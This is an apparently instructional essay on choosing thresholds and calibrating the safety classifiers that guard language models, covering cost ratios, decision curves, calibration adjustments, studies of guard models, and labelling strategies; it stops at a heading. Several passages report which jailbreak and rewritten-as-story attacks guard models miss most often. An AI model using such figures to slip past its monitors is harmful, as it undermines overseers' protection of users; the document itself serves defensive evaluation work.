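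Thresholds above 0.5 imply that a false positive is worse than a miss. That can be reasonable for a spam filter, where a false positive hides a legitimate post and a miss only annoys readers. If hiding a legitimate post is ten times as bad as letting spam through, the threshold should be 10/11, or 0.91. A threshold above 0.5 is harder to defend for a guard against dangerous requests. OpenGuardrails' setting of 0.7, read as a probability, would make one false positive as bad as 2.3 misses.

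At a threshold of 0.01, the system accepts 99 false positives per harmful item, but only among items scored close to 0.01. Items with higher scores are more often harmful, so precision across all flagged items will be above 1%.

Inferring the costs of errors from a threshold gives the wrong answer if the scores aren't probabilities. If the invented system's scores were probabilities, its threshold of 0.70 would imply that its operator considers a false positive 2.3 times as bad as a miss. But the operator chose 0.70 over 0.90, accepting about 30 more false positives for each additional harmful exchange caught, which makes sense only if a miss is much worse than a false positive.

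### When scores are not probabilities

An operator can correct the scores first, or can apply the same costs to the ROC curve, which requires only that higher scores mean more risk. Suppose that lowering the threshold slightly raises recall by Δ*r* and the false positive rate by Δ*f*. With a base rate of π, the change is worthwhile if

$$\pi\,\Delta r\,(C_{FN} - C_{TP}) > (1-\pi)\,\Delta f\,(C_{FP} - C_{TN})$$

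The operator should therefore keep lowering the threshold until the slope of the curve, Δ*r*/Δ*f*, falls to

$$\text{slope} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{C_{FP} - C_{TN}}{C_{FN} - C_{TP}}$$

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give an example with five harmless items for every harmful one. If both errors are equally bad, the best threshold is where the ROC curve has a slope of 5, near its steep left end. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is where the slope is 1/5, much further to the right. Operators who know only roughly how much worse a miss is can calculate a range of slopes and rule out thresholds where the slope falls outside it.

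In the invented system, the base rate is 1 in 10,000, so the target slope is 9,999 divided by the cost ratio. The slope is about 333 between the thresholds of 0.90 and 0.70, and about 8 between 0.70 and 0.50. A cost ratio of 100 gives a target of about 100, so the operator should lower the threshold to 0.70 but no further. If harmful exchanges became ten times rarer, the target would rise to about 1,000, and 0.90 would be the best of the three thresholds.

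An operator who uses the slope rule has to estimate the base rate separately. The formula for calibrated scores doesn't need this estimate, because a true probability already reflects how common harm is. The slope is also hard to measure with only a few hundred harmful examples, because the curve is jagged. It is usually easier to calculate the total cost of errors at each candidate threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest total, though a different sample might favour a different threshold.

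### What automatic criteria assume

Developers often skip the costs and let software find the threshold that maximises a performance measure. Every such measure implies a cost ratio. Three common ones give three different answers for the invented system, and none selects 0.70:

| Measure | Implied cost ratio | Best option for the invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | Flag nothing |
| F1 | (2 − *F*)/*F*, where *F* is the highest achievable F1 | 0.90 |
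| Youden index | (1 − π)/π, here 9,999 | 0.50 |

Accuracy, the share of items classified correctly, counts every error equally. With 100 harmful exchanges a day, flagging nothing causes 100 errors and the 0.90 threshold causes 140, so flagging nothing scores higher. Many papers report accuracy anyway. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy.

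The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It equals the vertical distance between the ROC curve and the diagonal, which is greatest where the curve's slope is 1. For calibrated scores, maximizing the index puts the threshold at the base rate, like the 41% threshold for ovarian cancer. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that the index treats the two errors as equally bad only if half the population has the disease. At a prevalence of 25%, it treats one miss as being as bad as three false positives, and at 75% the ratio is reversed. Smits objects that an oncologist is unlikely to consider a missed lung cancer less serious in men than in women just because more men have the disease.

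*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the Youden index to set what it calls the optimal threshold for classifiers that guard language models. It also gives a "pessimistic" threshold, equal to the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the classifier catches them all. Using the pessimistic threshold implies that no number of false positives could outweigh one miss. A single mislabelled example can determine this threshold, and there is no guarantee that the classifier will catch harmful items outside the data.

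The index suits some other tasks better. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for language models that judge other models' outputs, where the aim is often to measure how common a behaviour is. If the true rate of the behaviour changes by 10 percentage points, the measured rate changes by 10 points times the index, so a higher index preserves more of the difference. This is a good reason to use the index to compare models, but not to decide whether to block a particular reply. Smits also accepts the index for some medical screening, because misses should count for much more than false alarms when a disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor.

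*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that with calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can achieve. If that maximum is 0.8, the threshold is 0.4 and a miss counts as much as 1.5 false positives. If it is 0.2, the threshold is 0.1 and a miss counts as much as 9. The weight given to a miss therefore depends on how good the classifier is, not on how much damage the miss does. A classifier that can't tell harmful from harmless at all gets its highest F1 by flagging everything.

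The threshold that maximises F1 also depends on the other items in the batch. Lipton and colleagues consider an item with a 10% chance of being positive. Maximising F1 means flagging this item if it has the highest probability in its batch, but not if the batch contains many items with a 50% chance, because the threshold is then about 33%.

Their result also helps explain why two guards tested by Tasawong and colleagues had their highest F1 at a threshold near 0.1. On a test set that is half harmful, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67, so the best threshold for calibrated scores can't be below 0.33. Peaks near 0.1 suggest that these guards' scores understate the risk, at least on the balanced parts of the benchmark.

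### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit makes the cost ratio part of the performance measure. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to a trader's profit. True positives are the income, false positives are the spending, and the threshold probability sets the exchange rate between them. For *N* items,

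$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The fraction *t*/(1 − *t*) is one over the cost ratio. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for aggressive prostate cancer, which 10% of the men tested have. The test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, so among 100 men it finds 4 cancers and causes 9 unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, nine unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer, so the net benefit is 4 − 1 = 3 per 100 men, the same as for a test that finds 3 cancers and causes no unnecessary biopsies. Giving every man a biopsy would have a net benefit of zero.

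A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside lines for treating everyone and treating no one. In the same example, using a prediction model is best except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where giving everyone a biopsy is slightly better. Vickers and colleagues end the plot at 20% because they think no reasonable patient would insist on a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy.

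For the invented system, whose scores aren't probabilities, an operator can make the same comparison with fixed flagging thresholds. The table gives the net benefit in harmful exchanges stopped per day:

| Cost ratio | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55 | 40 | −403 |
| 100 | 59 | 80 | −3 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 89 | 87 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 90 | 92 |

Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero in every row. With a cost ratio of 100, the operator would therefore be slightly better off switching the system off than running it at a threshold of 0.50, even though it would catch 97% of harmful exchanges at that threshold.

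Unlike the AUC, net benefit falls when bad calibration leads to bad decisions. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted risk by ten. The ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that it was 4% and decline a biopsy.

### Objections to pricing errors

All of this requires knowing the costs, and often nobody does. Wynants and colleagues acknowledge that reliable data are rarely available and may not apply to another time or place. They suggest instead asking people for the highest and lowest number of false positives they would tolerate for one true positive. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of when donated kidneys should leave the standard order of offers, fixed seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 9 in advance. This prevents researchers from choosing the ratio that makes their system look best.

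An operator can often choose a threshold without an exact figure for how many false positives are as bad as one miss. For the invented system, 0.70 is the best of the three thresholds if the operator puts that number anywhere between 50 and 500. But if the range is 10 to 5,000, each of the three thresholds is best somewhere in it. Ranges that wide are likely for rare catastrophes.

Flores and colleagues propose averaging a model's performance over the plausible range of cost ratios. They tested this on predictions of breast cancer risk, where experts recommend preventive drugs at thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. A model trained for a 2% threshold performed worst over all possible thresholds but best within that range. Averaging identifies a clear best model, but it requires assigning weights to the ratios. Flores and colleagues weight them equally in their main version, and an operator would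 have to justify that choice too.

Another objection is that the costs fall on different people. A false positive hurts the user whose question goes unanswered, while a miss may hurt a stranger. Adding up the costs hides how they are spread. A thousand false positives a day might mean one each for a thousand users, or twenty each for fifty biology students. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook team's approach, which is to list the costs and benefits for each group, have the people responsible for products and policy choose the tradeoff, and then check whether the classifier achieves it. This makes clear who decides, but the people who bear the costs may still have no say.

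Using a range of ratios doesn't solve this problem either, because it treats disagreement between people as uncertainty about one number. In medicine, patients can sometimes choose for themselves. Flores and colleagues note that men who agree on the value of surviving prostate cancer may differ on how bad the side effects of treatment are, and each can apply his own threshold to a calibrated risk. But an AI company can't let users choose how much risk to impose on others.

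Some people reject the comparison itself, perhaps because they think no number of blocked homework questions is equivalent to a death. The operator's threshold still implies a cost ratio, but the operator may not believe in that ratio, just as a hospital's managers may set a budget without having put a price on a life. The implied ratio is best used as a check. If the people responsible find it indefensible, they should reconsider the threshold.

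A company that answers any chemistry questions accepts some risk of helping someone make a mass-casualty weapon, even though such a miss may seem too grave to trade against anything. Taken literally, this absolute form of the same objection treats a miss as infinitely bad, which sets the threshold at zero and makes the system block everything.

An operator can set a hard limit on one type of error and minimise the other. Provost and Fawcett call this the Neyman-Pearson criterion, and the invented system's limit of 1 false positive in 1,000 is an example. For grave harms, the limit would more naturally apply to misses. People who can't agree on a cost ratio may still agree that the system must catch 95% of harmful requests.

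A limit on an error rate still implies a trade-off between false positives and missed harmful exchanges, but leaves it unstated. Van Calster and colleagues argue that a minimum sensitivity has no basis in decision theory, because the threshold it leads to depends on the specificity and the prevalence. Requiring 95% recall would lower the invented system's threshold to 0.50, adding nearly 1,300 false positives for each additional harmful exchange caught. If harmful exchanges were one-tenth as common, the same requirement would add nearly 13,000. It can also be impossible to meet limits on both errors at once. None of the three thresholds catches 95% of harmful exchanges while flagging at most 1 in 1,000 harmless ones.

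A threshold that keeps risk within a limit on labelled examples may not do so on new ones. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested simple ways of choosing a threshold to meet a risk limit. The resulting risk exceeded the limit in roughly half of the settings, compared with 7.8% for a method that allows for sampling error.

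## Turning raw scores into probabilities

A raw score of 0.8 rarely means that an item has an 80% chance of being harmful, so applying the cost formula to raw scores can give the wrong threshold. Grouping a day's traffic in the invented system by combined score shows how wrong it can be:

| Combined score | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 3 | about 989,900 | 0.0003% |
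| 0.50 to 0.70 | 7 | about 9,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 30 | about 900 | 3% |
| 0.90 and above | 60 | about 100 | 38% |

If a miss is as bad as 100 false positives, the formula gives a threshold of about 1%. Applying that threshold to the raw scores would flag every exchange scored 0.01 or higher, while applying it to the last column flags the top two groups, which means a raw threshold of 0.70.

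The same mistake happens in medicine. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. The models rank patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the traditional threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model selects 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment. The other, which has the slightly higher AUC, overestimates risk and selects 206.

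### Why scores and frequencies disagree

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a network's depth, its width and some common training techniques affect how well its probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. A network can become more accurate while its probabilities become less reliable.

A change in the base rate can do far more damage. Suppose a classifier's scores are perfectly calibrated on a test set with a base rate of π, and the operator then uses it on traffic with a base rate of π′. The odds of harm for an item scored *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*) on the test set. On the new traffic, they become

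$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

On a test set that is half harmful, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that an exchange is harmful. On traffic where 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the same score means odds of 4 to 9,999, or a chance of about 0.04%. On that traffic, a raw score of about 0.99 corresponds to a true probability of 1%.

This correction assumes that harmful items score the same way in both places, and that harmless items do too. That assumption can be badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed with data from patients of whom 31% had the disease. In Innsbruck, 44% of patients had it, so the correction would have raised every predicted risk, but the model was already overestimating risk there. An operator who has labelled examples from real traffic should check the correction against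 them.

### Measuring the mismatch

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, an analyst sorts *N* items into *M* bins by the classifier's confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of items that the classifier got right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here *n*<sub>m</sub> is the number of items in bin *m*. Confidence usually means the probability of whichever class the classifier chose, so scores of 0.95 and 0.05 both count as 95% confidence. With 1,000 items in three bins, the calculation might look like this:

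| Average confidence | Items | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 90% | 8 points | 4.8 points |
| 80% | 300 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 points |
| 60% | 100 | 58% | 2 points | 0.2 points |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 8%.

Because the ECE weights each bin by its size, flagged items barely affect it when nearly all traffic is harmless. The hypothetical system flags about 1,090 exchanges out of 1,000,000. If their average score is 0.8 and only 8% are harmful, the gap is 72 percentage points, but it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the ECE. The system could therefore have an excellent ECE even with scores about ten times too high in the only range where it blocks anyone.

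Combining high and low scores in one bin can hide errors too. Suppose 80 of 100 items scored 0.95 are harmful, and none of 300 items scored 0.05 are. The classifier classifies 380 of the 400 items correctly, or 95%, which matches its 95% confidence in each prediction. The ECE is therefore zero, even though the high scores overstate the risk by 15 points.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which tests a new type of guard model, therefore also measures the share of items that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. This helps on benchmarks, but on real traffic it has the same weakness as the ECE. In the invented system, for example, harmless exchanges scored above 0.90 make up only 0.01% of traffic. A more useful check is to compare scores with frequencies separately for items near and above the threshold.

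### Three ways to adjust the scores

Temperature scaling divides the logit of every score by one number, the temperature *T*, and converts the result back to a probability:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The analyst chooses the temperature *T* that makes the labels in a calibration set most probable. This criterion penalises confident mistakes heavily. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. At *T* = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75.

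A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature, and no score can cross it. Temperature scaling therefore can't correct for a large change in the base rate, where a score of 0.8 may need to become 0.0004. Platt scaling can, because it adds a second number that shifts every logit by the same amount:

$$p' = \sigma\big(a \times \text{logit}(p) + b\big)$$

Temperature scaling is the special case where *a* = 1/*T* and *b* = 0. The correction for moving from a test set in which half the examples are harmful to a base rate of 1 in 10,000 is *a* = 1 and *b* = −9.21.

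*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models expressed near-total confidence in their answers to test questions but were right about as often as chance. For one of them, Gemma3-1B, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 68.7% to 26.2%. Platt scaling, which also adds a shift, reduced it to 3.0%.

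Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never fall as the raw score rises, without assuming a particular formula. If two equally large groups of items score around 0.6 and 0.7, and 30% of the first group but only 20% of the second are harmful, the method merges the groups and gives both a probability of 25%. This can correct a mismatch of almost any shape, but it creates ties, and a threshold can't separate tied items. In the study of small models, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3.

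| Adjustment | What the analyst fits | Labelled data | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | Least | None |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | A little more, including both harmful and harmless items | None, if *a* is positive |
| Isotonic regression | The height and position of every step | Most | Never reverses two items, but can tie them |

Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggestion that a precise curve of predicted against observed risk needs at least 200 patients with the condition and 200 without. Isotonic regression estimates such a curve, so it probably needs at least that many examples. With fewer, an operator can keep *a* at 1 and fit only the shift. Van Calster and colleagues also suggest starting there when a model needs updating. Harmful examples are usually the scarce ones, so whoever builds the calibration set has to work out where to find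 them.

The best adjustment depends on the shape of the scores. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that predict which customers will leave a phone company, isotonic regression worked best for four of five models. Temperature scaling failed when the scores clustered at two peaks, as guard models' scores often do. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tried all three adjustments on 18 guard models and 10 benchmarks. The guards' ECEs ranged from 6% to 28% before adjustment, and most fell below 2.5% afterward.

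### The same ranking gives the same trade-off

An adjustment that preserves the ranking of scores can't help a classifier catch more harm for the same number of false positives. With a temperature of 2, a threshold of 0.75 on the adjusted scores flags the same items as a threshold of 0.90 on the raw ones, and the ROC curve doesn't change. Isotonic regression can even leave the operator with fewer thresholds to choose from.

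*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tests a gate that decides which inputs a simpler model can handle safely. In one setting, recalibrating the gate cut its expected calibration error from 18.4% to 6.0%, but the share of inputs it could safely pass to the simpler model fell slightly. The paper concludes that a real improvement would need "a stronger gate, not better calibration".

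Calibration makes the threshold interpretable. The threshold then implies how serious the operator considers a missed harm relative to a false alarm, and anyone can dispute that judgment without knowing how the classifier works. If harm later becomes rarer, the operator can update the shift *b* and keep the same threshold, because each kind of error is still as serious as before.

Calibration still can't justify every threshold. *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) describes a video guard in which a fast classifier decides alone if its confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise passes the video to a slower model. The developers chose 0.9 from an analysis of the fast classifier's calibration, which is a better reason than most developers give. But on their validation videos, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the average time per video from 0.41 to 1.7 seconds without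 improving accuracy, which stayed between 82.0% and 82.9% and was highest at 0.6. Calibration shows how often the fast classifier is right, but the right escalation threshold also depends on how often the slower model would do better on the same videos.

### Nine guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine open guard models on 12 public benchmarks. Among the six guards that could classify users' prompts, the average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for Llama Guard. All nine could classify models' responses, where the average ECE ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier from the HarmBench project. Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10% as poor. Many of the guards were overconfident, with most of their predictions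 above 90% confidence.

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. Llama Guard's ECE was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data but 68.1% on HarmBench prompts. Every HarmBench prompt in the test is harmful, so accuracy equals recall, and the high ECE mostly reflects harmful requests that Llama Guard confidently labeled safe.

The guards were calibrated worse on jailbreak prompts, which attackers write to get past safeguards. Their ECEs ranged from 34.9% to 69.3% for these prompts and from 12.1% to 30.8% for the responses to them. WildGuard had the lowest ECE for prompts, but it was still 34.9%, even though its F1 was 92.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that jailbreak prompts differ more from ordinary prompts than the responses to them differ from ordinary responses. If so, an operator who expects attacks should trust probabilities from a prompt classifier less than those from a response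 classifier.

They also found that calibration depended on which model had written the response. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for responses from Qwen and 37.3% for responses from Koala. These figures are rough because each model contributed only 33 to 69 responses, spread over 15 bins. With so few items per bin, even a perfectly calibrated guard would have a sizeable ECE by chance.

The adjustments helped less than in the study of 18 guards. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many safe ones worded like dangerous ones, and used it on every other benchmark. For responses, average ECE fell by at most 3.3 points for eight of the nine guards and rose for MD-Judge. For prompts, no guard's average changed by more than 2.2 points. The choice of XSTest is probably part of the reason, since the researchers report that validation data from the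 same domain gives better temperatures.

Contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data, was more successful on prompts. The analyst gives the guard a meaningless input, such as a single space, and corrects for whichever answer it favours. WildGuard gives a space a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the correction multiplies every prompt's odds of being unsafe by 199, which turns a score of 0.01 into 0.67. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's data, where about 69% of prompts are safe.

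Across all seven prompt benchmarks, contextual calibration improved the average ECE of five of the six guards. But two of those benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, and an adjustment that raises scores will tend to improve ECE on them. Without those two benchmarks, the average improves for only two guards. The evidence for using contextual calibration on mostly harmless traffic is therefore weak.

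### Scores stuck at zero or one

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared one of them with ResponseGuard, which scores a request, a response and any image in a single pass. ResponseGuard's expected calibration error was 4.3%, and fitting one temperature reduced it to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When Na limited that guard's false positive rate to 1%, its recall fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

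If a classifier gives both harmless and harmful items a score of 1, any threshold must flag all of them or none. Temperature scaling can lower those scores, but it can't recover the lost ranking between the items.

Na's two guards differ in their underlying models and training, so something besides reasoning might explain the gap. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested the same fine-tuned safety classifier with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5, but lowered its recall from 40.0% to 13.8% at a false positive rate of 1%.

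The researchers also tracked how scores changed as models reasoned. In one case, a model began by giving a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe and ended at 99%. The average score across many false positives rose steadily towards certainty. By the end, their scores looked much like those of correct detections.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 did not solve the problem. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, average recall at a 1% false positive rate was 15.5% with stated confidence and 16.8% with scores taken from the probabilities of its answer words. With reasoning turned off, recall was 10.0% and 30.6%, respectively. Chegini and colleagues suggest that stated confidence takes too few distinct values to allow fine adjustment of the threshold.

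Averaging the scores from the two modes, with and without reasoning, worked better. On one set of questions about COVID-19, where the task was to detect unsupported answers, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it, and 79.2% with the averaged scores. The researchers did not test averaging on harmful content, so a guard's developer would need to do so.

### When the input changes form

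A classifier that is well calibrated on complete responses can still perform poorly on partial ones. Na also ran ResponseGuard after each sentence of a response as it appeared, and stopped the response if the score reached 0.5. This stopped 95.0% of harmful responses early, but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Repeated checks probably contribute to these interruptions, since a single high score stops the response.

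In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested a larger change. They trained a small guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation or a log of an AI agent's actions. One version of the training penalised the guard when its confidence didn't match how reliably it judged the same case in other forms, with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. They then set a confidence threshold so that the guard would decide at least 80% of the development examples itself and refer the rest to a reviewer. They applied that threshold to three benchmarks with unfamiliar log formats or written policies.

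| Benchmark | Decided by guard, without penalty | Decided by guard, with penalty | F1 on those items, without penalty | F1 on those items, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34% | 73% | 88% | 75% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 78% | 80% | 67% |
| DynaBench | 41% | 76% | 85% | 82% |

With the penalty, the threshold came close to its intended 80%. Without it, the guard would have sent more than half of the items to reviewers. Pham and colleagues take this as evidence that calibrated thresholds transfer better, and it does support using them to plan reviewers' workload. But the guard trained with the penalty did worse on the items it decided itself, because it accepted harder ones. These results therefore don't show that a threshold set to limit errors would keep them within that limit on a new interface.

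Temperature scaling transferred less well. When Pham and colleagues fitted it on their own validation data, the average ECE on the new benchmarks was 18.5%, compared with 7.9% for the version trained with the penalty. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that predict whether a guard's decision is right. On unfamiliar datasets, these models still ranked decisions well, but even the best-calibrated one had an ECE of 20.6%. An operator who extends a chat guard to agent logs should therefore expect to refit the adjustment on labelled logs, even if the guard still ranks them well.

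## Building the calibration set

The calibration set is the set of labelled examples that operators use to adjust scores or choose thresholds. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges from the invented system's traffic would contain, on average, one harmful exchange, so the operators would have to label two full days of traffic to collect 200. They therefore have to assemble the set from several sources that suit different purposes.

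### Where the examples come from

| Source | Good evidence for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the operator's own traffic | False positive rate | Almost no harmful examples |
| Public conversation sets | A rough false positive rate before launch | Different users, models and dates |
| Benchmarks | Comparing classifiers | The designers chose the mix, often about half harmful |
| Attacks written by experts or red-teamers | Recall against those attacks | Real attackers may try others |
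| Synthetic examples | Kinds of harm that nobody has collected | The intended label may be wrong |

A false positive rate is an average over harmless items, so it depends on which harmless items are in the set. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports how one probe for cyberattack requests performed on nine test sets, all at the same threshold:

| Test set | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% flagged |
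| Harmless: very long prompts built from coding traffic | 1.2% flagged |
| Harmless: security questions chosen by experts | 6.7% flagged |
| Harmless: synthetic conversations about security | 11.5% flagged |
| Attacks: expert prompts altered with known jailbreaks | 2.4% missed |
| Attacks: hidden in very long prompts | 3.0% missed |
| Attacks: short expert prompts | 8.6% missed |
| Attacks: synthetic conversations that turn malicious | 26.3% missed |
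| Attacks: rewritten as stories by a language model | 42.5% missed |

If 1% of a service's harmless traffic is security questions and the rest is ordinary coding, this probe's false positive rate would be about 0.8%. At a security company where half the harmless traffic is security questions, it would be 3.7%, so neither operator could learn its own rate from the other's data.

False positive rates are best measured on the deployment's own traffic. Recall has no equivalent natural mix of examples, because attackers choose what to send and change it when it fails. The probe missed 17% of attacks on average across the five sets, but that figure would change if the researchers had collected more stories and fewer jailbreaks. Recall is therefore best reported separately for each type of attack. Past attacks from production can make the calibration set more realistic, but operators mostly know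 about the ones their classifier flagged, and measured recall on those will be very high whatever the true rate is.

Before launch, an operator has no traffic and may turn to a public collection such as WildChat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) explains that WildChat's conversations came from free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine learning models, and that heavy users are overrepresented. The standard release of WildChat-4.8M also leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations, nearly a third of the full set, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). Some of those are probably crude but harmless, the kind a guard is most likely to flag by mistake. WildChat is also repetitive. A filter for recurring phrases cut about a million English conversations to 248,000, so a few popular prompts could substantially change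 a measured false positive rate.

WildChat was only a rough guide to how much production traffic Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers would refuse. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used WildChat to estimate how often new OpenAI models would misbehave after release. These estimates separated common failures from rare ones, but estimates from recent production data were closer, with an error factor of 1.75, which would turn a true rate of 1% into an estimate of 1.75% or 0.57%. A matching overall rate can also hide differences between users. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two other classifiers to each flag 0.1% of WildChat, but found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other two did.

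Benchmarks have a different bias. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) point out in *PluriHarms* that safety datasets contain too many clear extremes and too few borderline cases, which are the ones a threshold has to divide. To fill that gap, they had a language model write versions of the same request at 11 levels of harm, and 100 people rated 150 of the results. The intended levels correlated with the human ratings at 0.59. The researchers deliberately picked mostly middle levels, which may have lowered the correlation, but it is too low to use the intended level as a label.

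In practice, operators combine sources. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, OpenAI tests on high-risk prompts as well as real-world data because it estimates that only 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users, depending on the problem, have conversations that show signs of a mental health emergency or emotional reliance. Testing on high-risk prompts can show how often the model fails in these conversations, but not how often they happen.

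### Sampling by score band

Operators can get more from their own traffic by labelling a larger share of the items that score near or above the threshold. They divide the traffic into score bands, label a random sample from each, and give each labelled item a weight equal to the number of items it stands for. If band *b* contains *N*<sub>b</sub> items, of which reviewers label *n*<sub>b</sub> and find *h*<sub>b</sub> harmful, then

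$$\text{estimated number of harmful items} = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{n_b}\, h_b$$

For one day of the invented system's traffic, 2,625 labels might give these results:

| Combined score | Exchanges | Labelled | Harmful found | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 989,903 | 1,000 | 0 | 990 | 0 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 9,007 | 1,000 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 930 | 465 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
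| 0.90 and above | 160 | 160 | 60 | 1 | 60 |

The estimates are close to the true values: a precision of 8%, a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 91%. Without the weights, the false positive rate would appear to be 22%, because reviewers labelled so many of the flagged exchanges. A simple random sample of 2,625 exchanges would probably have contained two or three flagged exchanges and no harmful ones.

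The recall estimate is much less certain than it looks. If reviewers had found a single harmful exchange in the lowest band, it would have counted as 990, and the estimated recall would have dropped from 91% to 8%. Finding none is only weak reassurance, because if that band contained 500 harmful exchanges, a sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 60% of the time. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a tool for building image classifiers, left the weights out partly because the lowest band's weight would be so large. Omitting them makes the results less variable, but the results no longer estimate the real rates. A better remedy is to split the lowest band using another signal, such as user reports or an unrelated classifier, and label more of the suspicious part.

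*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a poor classifier makes the method's estimate less precise but can't bias it, because a person decides each label. The gains from the method vary. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) drew 60 items from each tenth of the score range and repeated this 1,000 times. The spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 under random sampling, while the spread of the precision estimates fell only from 0.045 to 0.036. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combined bands with score-based sampling inside each band. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimated error rate by a factor of about 9 for a classifier of handwritten digits, but only 1.4 for one that predicts credit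 defaults.

Oversampling high-scoring items too heavily can also make estimates less precise. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that picks posts for labelling with a probability proportional to their views times their risk score. Its samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In a simulation, using the risk score this way narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but using the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider again, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

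### How far raters agree

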